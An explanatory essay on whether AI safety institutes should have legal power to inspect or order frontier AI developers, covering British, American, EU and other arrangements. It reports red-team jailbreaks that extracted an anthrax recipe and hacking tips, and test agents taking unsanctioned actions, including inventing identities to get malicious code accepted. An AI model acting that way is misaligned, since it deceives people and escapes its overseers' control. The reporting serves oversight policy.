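# Should AI safety institutes have legal power over developers?

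## What AI safety institutes do and what they can require

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that evaluates advanced AI systems. Its staff test what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold against attempts to get round them. They focus mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. A frontier model's developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes, according to a New York Times story that The Indian Express carried in 2026, but the British and American ones came first. Neither has any legal power over developers.

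The British institute grew out of a May 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, got the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree that officials could test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). His government founded the AI Safety Institute that November. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists its functions as evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between government, companies and researchers. According to the same document, the institute "is not a regulator", has no responsibility for release decisions, and does not aim to declare any system safe through its evaluations. The case for doing the work inside government was that most tests of the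 most advanced models took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results, and that some national-security tests require secret information only governments hold.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and leave bias and free speech to others.

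The American institute has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary presented the change as a move away from regulation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an order, signed by President Trump in September 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most writing about it predates this latest change and uses CAISI.

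NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Staff make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign systems. They also have the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, an unusual duty for staff who also look for dangers in that technology.

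### How a voluntary test runs

Before a test, the testers and the developer agree on terms, which determine how much the testers can learn. In June 2023 Sunak announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. His officials, who had to work out what that meant, asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained network and let anyone with the hardware run the model. The developers refused because weights are their most valuable property and handing them to one government would invite the same request from others. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface.

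The remaining concern was that a company able to watch the tests on its own servers might adjust the model to pass them. TIME reports that the two sides compromised. The developers would keep no logs of the tests and would not make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers would keep classified material out of what they typed.

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. By May 2026 it had renegotiated both and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what the underlying model can do. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

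Britain's AI Security Institute tests both what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. To keep secrets out of their prompts, testers ask about harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained to TIME that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus could give the same advice about a dangerous one. A separate red team, which plays the attacker, tries to get past the safeguards. The Indian Express describes four of its members asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Other staff measure what models can do on their own, for instance by setting them a simulated 32-step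 attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The institute also studies whether systems can copy themselves or evade human control.

The testers then send their findings to the developer, whose engineers try to fix the problem and report back. There is some sign that safeguards have improved. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* (2025), which summarises the institute's first trends report, the institute found a way past the protections of every system tested, but the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak (one technique that works against a model's safety rules generally) rose from minutes to several hours across successive models. It is hard to say how much the institute contributed to this, since the developers were working on the same problem themselves.

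The developer decides what to do with the findings, and the institute has no say over the release. The institute also cannot certify a model as safe because, as Irving told TIME, the science of evaluation is too weak to rule out all risks. The British institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, but it often discloses neither its results nor whether the company acted on them. CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), though CAISI's web page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

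### A ladder of powers

All of this depends on developers' consent. The measures a government might take, with or without that consent, can be ranked roughly by how much they leave to the developer, from most to least.

1. Request information. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies, and they published them. A refusal would have broken no law.
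2. Demand information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, ordered seven companies, OpenAI and xAI among them, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions.
3. Demand model access. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may require a developer to open a general-purpose model to its evaluators.
4. Require a test. China's 2023 rules on generative AI oblige companies to carry out a security assessment of public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people.
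5. Require a fix. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, then told OpenAI to explain its data use to users and bring in age checks. The service returned within weeks.
6. Delay release. In June 2026 OpenAI put off the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The US government had only asked. A legal power to delay would bind a developer that said no.
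7. Withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company disabled both.
8. Fine. In 2025 the same Italian authority fined Luka, the company behind the Replika chatbot, €5 million.

The second, third and fourth rungs are the power to inspect, meaning the legal power to obtain information, access or testing without the developer's consent. The fifth, sixth and seventh are the power to order, meaning the legal power to require changes, delay, restriction or withdrawal. A public body that can both order and penalise is a regulator.

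The fine belongs at the top only loosely, because its main use is to enforce the demands on the other rungs. A demand that nobody can back with a penalty is in practice close to a request. Coercion, meaning compliance secured by force or the threat of a penalty, can therefore start as low as the second rung. Not every developer would rank the rungs this way, since a company might be more willing to pay a modest fine than to hand over its weights.

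### Who holds which rung

Privacy and consumer laws apply to AI companies in many countries, as the Italian and Federal Trade Commission cases show. The table omits such general laws except US export controls, which the government has applied to models themselves. It is current as of December 2026.

| | The institute | Inspect (rungs 2–4) | Order (rungs 5–7) | Fine (rung 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
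| UK | AI Security Institute: requests only | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| US federal | CAISI: requests only | Nobody | Commerce Department, through export controls | Commerce Department, for breach of export controls |
| EU | AI Office, part of the European Commission | Commission: information, access and tests | Commission: fixes, restriction, withdrawal; no routine approval before release | Commission: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
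| Japan | AI Safety Institute: requests only | Government may investigate; companies must cooperate, with no penalty if they do not | Guidance and advice only | Nobody |
| China | AI Safety and Development Association: no legal powers | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities: security assessment, filing, inspection | The same authorities: correction, suspension of a service | The same authorities, under cybersecurity and data law |

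In both the EU and the United States, the institute is part of a larger body that can issue orders and fines. The Commission's powers come from a law on AI, which it has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. The Commerce Department's powers come from general export-control law. Japan's row in the table reflects its AI Promotion Act of 2025, which relies on cooperation. China's rules are compulsory, and regulators there treat assessment and filing as a condition of public launch. But the rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories.

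The British row is empty because the government has chosen not to give its institute legal powers, or has at least delayed doing so. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a House of Commons committee counted the lack of statutory access to models among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards. Ministers had promised stronger protections the month before, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026) that the announcement gave regulators no new powers and placed no obligation on developers. By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon under its voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026) reports, but in September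 some American models had not reached it.

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Mondaq, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary, and a clause in the order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Ten days later, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

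The export controls did not legally contradict the clause, which limits only what the order itself authorises, because export control is an older power. As a result, the federal government could force a model out of use but had no settled power to inspect it first. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. The controls ended on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the commerce secretary quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A power to inspect would have secured roughly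 the same commitments at the start.

### Power, authority and right

A list of who holds which power does not tell us who ought to. For that we need some distinctions from political philosophy.

The British institute was built to have theoretical authority, the standing that gives others reason to believe what it says. When the red team reports that a chatbot has given out a workable recipe for anthrax, a minister who knows no biology has good reason to believe it. The institute does not claim practical authority, which is the standing to give directives that others have a duty to follow. A judge has practical authority over the parties in a case, even if both their lawyers know more law than she does.

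Justification is also different from legitimacy. As the philosopher A. John Simmons uses the terms, to justify an institution is to show that it is good or just enough to be worth having, while its legitimacy is its right to rule particular people. A well-run charity may be worth having and still have no right to tax its neighbours. Theories of legitimacy differ on whether the right to rule includes a right to coerce, a right to be obeyed, or both.

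Legal power is whatever power the law confers, and it may not match what people have a moral right to do. Under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, federal commissioners had full legal power, but no moral right, to send a person into slavery. They earned ten dollars for doing so and five for letting the person go. Members of the Boston Vigilance Committee, who hid and defended the people the commissioners were after, had a moral right to obstruct the commissioners, although Congress had made that a crime.

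The law alone does not settle whether an institute has a moral right to demand access to a model, or whether a developer does wrong by refusing. Anyone who proposes changing the current arrangements has to specify which powers over frontier models should exist and whether the institute, a separate regulator or government-licensed private auditors should hold them.

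## The case for voluntary cooperation

One answer is to create no new powers. The institute would go on testing by agreement, and no regulator or auditor would be able to compel access. The Trump administration holds this view on principle, while British ministers support it less firmly, as an arrangement that works for now. The big developers have mostly been content with it. The UK government's 2024 paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* names Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the government's supporters. Companies are likely to favour a scheme that lets them say no, so their support is weak evidence for it.

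### The arguments

The most familiar argument is that developers share more with an institute they choose to work with than with one that can compel them. A law can require a company to hand over a model and its test records, but it is much harder to write one that makes an engineer volunteer that a model has been behaving strangely.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, argues that goodwill has given Britain access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He told Reuters that no other country outside the United States has this access, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Britain's institute was also the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, attributes to trust.

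Access of this kind can be extensive. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 the institute ran 122 cyber tests on agents, which are models that act on their own with software tools. The testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests. Outsiders ordinarily cannot do this without the developer's help. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed and the institute found no real-world harm, but the results reflected poorly on both companies.

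None of this proves that voluntary cooperation works better than legal power. The EU is the obvious comparison, but the European Commission could not enforce its demands for access until August 2026, after the British institute had already seen Mythos. The institute also has many skilled testers. Developers may have cooperated because they wanted free advice from those testers, and they might have wanted it just as much if the law had required them to give access.

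Sanctions might also make the tests less informative. If a bad result can keep a model off the market, the developer has a reason to hand over only what the statute lists and to bring lawyers to every meeting. It even has a reason to do less thorough testing of its own, since nobody can demand to see evidence of a danger that was never recorded. If a bad result leads only to a list of things to fix, the company loses only some engineering time by being candid.

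This is plausible, but it applies mainly to the power to give orders, such as blocking a release. Developers would have much less to fear from a body that could demand access but not block a release, at least if it kept its findings from anyone who could. A voluntary arrangement also doesn't rule out sanctions. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 came days after CAISI had apparently tested one of them. The test seems to have had little influence, but the timing may still worry a developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model.

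Another argument for voluntary cooperation is that evaluation methods change within months, while statutes last for decades. In February 2026, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that static forms of regulation "may not be best adapted to where we are likely to go" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). When a member of the committee pointed out that Britain requires prior approval for medicines but not for AI, he replied that AI is more like the internet. He said it has so many uses that regulators do better to check for particular harms after release, while the institute studies the models beforehand and helps developers reduce the risks.

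The July tests show a problem a statute could face. As eWeek points out, a law requiring tests of "models" would have to specify whether it meant the bare model or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. Legislators drafting such a law in 2023 would probably not have had agents in mind.

But a statute need not specify any tests. Parliament could give a body the power to demand access and let it choose its own methods and change them as often as it liked. Narayan's government has legislated in roughly this way. Ministers worried that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, so they asked Parliament for what Narayan called "permissive powers" to bring them in later. They had those powers by May 2026, in the Crime and Policing Act, according to the Commons exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces. The need to change tests quickly is a good reason to keep them out of legislation,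 but a weak reason to do without a legal right of access.

Developers might also not comply with British requirements. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of the firms building the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. If Britain alone required a test, a developer could launch elsewhere first or leave Britain out, and the institute would know less than it does now.

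In July, Narayan described Britain's weak bargaining position in evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Britain is not spending large sums of public money on its own frontier language model, so it has to build what he called "strategic leverage" in other ways, by securing enough chips, buying them from more than one supplier, and developing its own strengths in fields such as chip design and drug discovery. Until it has that leverage, a compulsory test looks risky because Britain depends on the companies it would be testing.

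This argument applies to countries like Britain, though, and it gives the United States no reason to forgo legal power, since most of these developers are American. It is also in tension with the argument from trust, because a country too weak to compel a foreign company may be too weak to keep the company's goodwill when the company's own government objects. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them.

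The last argument is that a government able to block a model may do so for bad reasons. It might favour a company that flatters it, or delay a model whose answers it dislikes. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to use models that his administration considers ideologically biased. The order applies only to the government's own use. An administration with similar views and a veto over releases could also decide which models everyone else may use.

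The companies might also end up controlling the regulator, which economists call regulatory capture. Large developers can afford to comply with a licensing scheme and lobby over its terms, but small ones often cannot, so the licence protects incumbents from competition. A House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of capture in AI, the Society for Computers & Law reported. The committee feared that a few rich firms would dominate the market, and such firms can influence a government whether or not it issues licences.

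Both dangers are much greater if an institute can give developers orders than if it can only inspect them. An inspector can leak trade secrets or be a nuisance, but it cannot keep a rival's product off the market.

### The American order and accord

The American voluntary approach is based on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. It gave officials 60 days to devise a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The order does not mention CAISI by name, and its threshold does not cover biological or chemical risks.

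Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and security against insiders.

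The order expressly states that it does not authorise licensing or preclearance for the development, publication, release or distribution of a model. A separate clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, including export controls.

In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House argues that American companies lead the world in AI, so government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them", and that it should not pick winners and losers. The administration objects to government getting in the way of business and does not claim that compulsory tests would work badly, so better-designed tests would not answer its objection.

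An earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to the law firm Fenwick's briefing *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Trump changed his mind before signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. If that is right, the industry weakened a scheme that was already voluntary, which complicates the argument against licensing on the grounds that industry would capture the regulator.

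Fenwick also notes that the federal government is a significant customer for many of these companies. A developer that hopes to sell to the government has a strong reason to accept its invitations, so "voluntary" cooperation involves some pressure.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their models had got into outside systems during tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

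The signatories committed their companies to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

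The accord creates no legal duties. It also provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the companies can presumably choose their own. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as quoted in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

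The accord's supporters disagree about its purpose. Sacks seemed to treat the matter as settled when he announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The text is compatible with both views, since it allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

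### British policy since 2024

British ministers now defend a voluntary system that they spent much of this period promising to replace. In early 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, said that a Labour government would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code". Developers would have to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*.

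Labour won the election that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, proposed binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. He named no AI bill, as Bird & Bird's lawyers noted in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Later that year Kyle, by then technology secretary, said the voluntary agreements were working but the leading developers needed a legal obligation. Tech Monitor reported that his bill would make the agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, independent of his department. He expected to present it in that session of Parliament.

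At the end of June 2025 an MP asked whether the government would make testing before release mandatory. The minister Feryal Clark replied in July that it would "bring forward AI legislation" to honour Labour's manifesto, according to the written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Starmer left office without doing so. By September 2026 the government of his successor, Andy Burnham, had still made no progress on it and had also rejected a "kill switch" for use in emergencies, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

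By then ministers had changed their argument. Kyle had said that voluntary testing worked and should therefore become law, but in August 2026 Narayan said that it worked and law could wait. He told Reuters that if regulation came to look like a better way of protecting the public, "of course, we will look at it", as reported in ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. He did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism". That is reasonable, but he said it weeks after agents had broken out of their test environments, and he did not specify what else would have to happen before the government regulated. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

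On 30 November 2026, Burnham used much more alarming terms than his minister had. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build their successors without human control. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. One of its principles would be that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, but he announced no power to compel a test.

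Burnham's government does not object to compulsion in principle. In the same statement he promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. A water company would therefore have to report a serious attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would have no duty to let anyone test it beforehand.

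### If a developer refuses

The main objection to voluntary cooperation is that a developer can withdraw its consent when it matters most. A company can easily agree to a test when the model is probably harmless and the launch is months away, but agreeing is much harder when its own engineers have found something alarming, a rival is about to release, and investors are waiting. A voluntary system is therefore least reliable for the models that most need testing. Narayan came close to conceding this in October, when he said that a country relying on other people's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, as The Indian Express reports.

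A developer can also consent to the test and ignore the result. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's work before release had not stopped xAI's chatbot, Grok, from producing more than three million sexualised images. The institute concentrates on security risks, so it may not have looked for this one. Even if it had found the problem, it could not have required xAI to fix it.

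U.S. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national-security oversight, according to MeriTalk. In November 2026, he and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would require developers to show their most powerful models to the NSA before release.

Defenders of the voluntary system reply that governments can keep legislation in reserve. A developer that expects legislation if it refuses to cooperate has good reason to keep cooperating, so the prospect of a law achieves some of what a law would, without the drawbacks. Narayan's remarks in August and the accord's line about codifying its steps both amount to mild threats of this kind.

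The threat works only if developers believe it. Labour promised a statute in 2024 but has not produced one, and no minister has said what event would trigger it. Democrats will control the US Congress from January 2027, and some Republicans also want restrictions. But legislators have not agreed on what a law should contain, and Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

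A reserve power would also have to exist before a developer refuses a test, because even a willing legislature takes months to pass a bill and the developer could release its model the same week. Parliament would grant the power, and ministers would leave it unused for as long as developers cooperated. Narayan's government obtained such a power over chatbots but has not announced plans for one over frontier models.

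## The case for an institute that inspects and a separate regulator that orders

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a new regulator to hold any reserve power Parliament might create over frontier models. The institute looks like the natural choice, since nobody else in government knows the models so well, but the committee would give it a different role. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the committee's Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members propose that the institute supply the evidence and the regulator give the orders.

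### What the committee found

The committee's best evidence came from a hearing on 13 October. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, accepted that his staff could not stop a company from releasing a model they thought dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which now oversees the institute, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now.

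The developers disagreed with one another. Anthropic's representative, Lord Booth-Smith, said the rules should be compulsory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some compulsory elements, starting with incident reporting. When asked directly whether he supported a binding legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind replied that his company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed to the sector regulators Britain already has.

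The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. Better access would not solve the last problem. If both see the same test results and the company decides the model is safe enough, the company's view prevails because only the company can act. According to the Society for Computers & Law, MPs also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The same test result might therefore stop a launch at one company but not at another.

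That is why the committee also asks for a regulator that could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, delay or prohibit deployment, suspend a service whose risks nobody can control, and pause high-risk training and testing. The power to pause training and testing is a large one, but the summer's incidents happened during tests, and a regulator with power only over releases could not have intervened.

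Developers of systems that the government designates as high-risk would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This partly answers the worry that a statute could not keep up with the difference between a bare model and an agent with passwords and internet access, since giving a model those things would presumably count as a change in its use.

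The committee worked quickly, announcing its inquiry the day after the hearing and agreeing its report on 10 November, though it also drew on evidence from earlier in the year. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, had told Wired that the hearing was meant to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted, so he had already made up his mind on that point. But the important facts came from the officials who run the system, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate its weakness.

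### Who decides what

The committee divides the work among three parties. Ministers decide what risks society should accept, the institute provides the technical evidence, and the regulator enforces the resulting requirements.

Virologists and testers are the right people to judge how much a model that knows a lot about viruses would help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Deciding how much help is too much means weighing a small chance of catastrophe against the medical research that the same knowledge makes possible, and a virologist has no special standing to settle that for everyone else. The committee holds that such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

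This only works if ministers decide what the limits are. The committee lists the absence of defined harms and risk thresholds first among its ten gaps, and a minister may well prefer to leave that gap open, because it is harder to blame anyone when a limit is vague. The regulator would then have to invent limits case by case, or the institute would in effect set them by choosing which results to call alarming.

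The government already accepts part of this division. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament in April 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions. Andy Burnham drew on the institute's evidence in November and then chose the policy himself. The institute had briefed him by letter on the growing risks, and he asked it to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street. He told MPs that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

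His choice, made 12 days after the committee published its report, did not include a regulator. His government had already rejected a kill switch in September. Lawyers writing for Mondaq argued that such a switch could work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it. By convention, a government replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply would be due by mid-January 2027.

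The Ada Lovelace Institute had reached a similar conclusion on 13 July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that it found the AI Security Institute has world-class technical capacity but little connection to anyone who can act on its findings, which leaves a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when someone identifies a harm.

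The committee would have ministers set the limits, while the Ada Lovelace Institute would have the regulator set the conditions for release. A regulator can move faster than a minister and has less reason to fear pressure from chief executives, but voters cannot remove it. The two plans are compatible if ministers set a general limit and the regulator turns it into conditions for a particular model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights would give the regulator a larger role. Its chair, Alex Sobel, calls in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* for a single AI regulator that would set policy as well as enforce it.

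The Ada Lovelace plan also raises the question of who should hold the power to inspect. It seems better to let the institute demand access as a matter of routine, and to bring in the regulator only when a decision is needed. If the regulator held the power, the institute could remain a purely technical body that never threatens anyone, but every compulsory test would begin with a demand from the body that can block the launch, and the developer would reasonably take that as a sign of suspicion.

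Australia's government has proposed something close to this split, though none of it is law yet. On 10 November 2026 it announced that developers of frontier models would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and that a new AI safety regulator would enforce both duties, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A parliamentary committee has since recommended giving the country's AI Safety Institute more money and having evaluators work inside the laboratories with access similar to an employee's.

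### Why separate them

The argument from candour supports separation quite well, although supporters of the voluntary system use it against legal powers in general. It counts mainly against orders and fines, which a government can give to a separate regulator instead of the inspector. Accident investigators and some workplace researchers operate on this principle.

But formally separating the institute from the regulator will not make developers candid if the institute passes everything it learns straight to the regulator, because developers would see two offices of the same government. As a partial solution, the Australian committee wants to extend existing "limited-use" protections, which stop regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies must give to certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise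 what they found.

A British law could apply the same idea to the institute's findings, with one exception. The regulator could use them to stop a dangerous model, since otherwise there would be little point in having them, but not to fine the company for building it. A developer that volunteered bad news would then risk a delay but not a fine, so it would have less reason to keep quiet, though still some.

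A second reason for separation is that the power to give orders can make an institute less candid about its tests. Suppose an institute has blocked a model, at great cost to its developer, and one of its own staff then finds a mistake in the test. The institute now has to admit that it did serious damage for nothing. Its managers may be honest enough to do so, but it would be better not to depend on that. Testers may also start to understate alarming results if they know that such a result will automatically stop a launch and bring pressure from the developer's lawyers and perhaps a minister.

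Separation also makes it easier to see who failed. If an institute sends a regulator a written finding and the regulator does nothing, a parliamentary committee can ask for that document. Inside a single body, the warning and the decision to ignore it may both stay in internal emails. But a single body could gain much the same advantage by publishing its scientists' findings separately.

All of this requires an institute that is independent of both ministers and the regulator. An institute that answers to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, is poorly suited to this role because a prime minister who can ask it to publish a letter could also ask it to withhold one. Peter Kyle's 2024 plan to make the institute an arm's-length body would have helped, and the committee's design gives ministers a new reason to revive that plan.

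### A week before launch

Suppose Parliament has passed a bill along the lines the committee proposed, and a developer plans to release a model on a Monday. Ministers have already made regulations that forbid the release of any model that gives people without specialist training substantial help in making a biological weapon.

On the Monday before, the institute's red team finds a universal jailbreak. Once jailbroken, the model gives detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus that stands in for a dangerous one. The institute reports the technique, how many attempts it took, how many of the answers a virologist judged correct, and how the model compares with those already on the market. It also states what the testers do not know, chiefly whether an amateur could carry out the steps with real equipment. It makes no recommendation about release. The institute sends the report to the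 developer and the regulator at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording first.

By Wednesday the developer has replied. Its engineers have built a filter against the jailbreak, and its lawyers argue that all the advice is already in textbooks. The institute tests the filter and finds that it stops the original technique but not a slight variation.

On Thursday the regulator has to decide whether the model probably crosses the ministers' limit. The test records show the model spotting and correcting a user's mistakes, which a textbook cannot do. A model that only repeated what is in a library would add little to the danger, but this one does more, so the regulator concludes that it crosses the limit. Then it looks for the mildest order that would deal with the problem. It could ban the model outright, let the developer launch with answers on virology switched off, if the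 developer can do that reliably, or allow sales to vetted customers only. It limits sales to vetted customers, delays the general release by three weeks, and gives its reasons in writing.

The order lasts only three weeks because the evidence is thin. Nobody has shown that the model would cause a death, but the regulator should not have to wait for that proof. The order lapses unless the regulator can justify a new one, and by then the institute will have had time to run a better test. If the finding was wrong, the developer has lost three weeks and perhaps some customers. That is a real loss, but not an extreme one by the industry's own standards. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said his company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, WSOC-TV reports.

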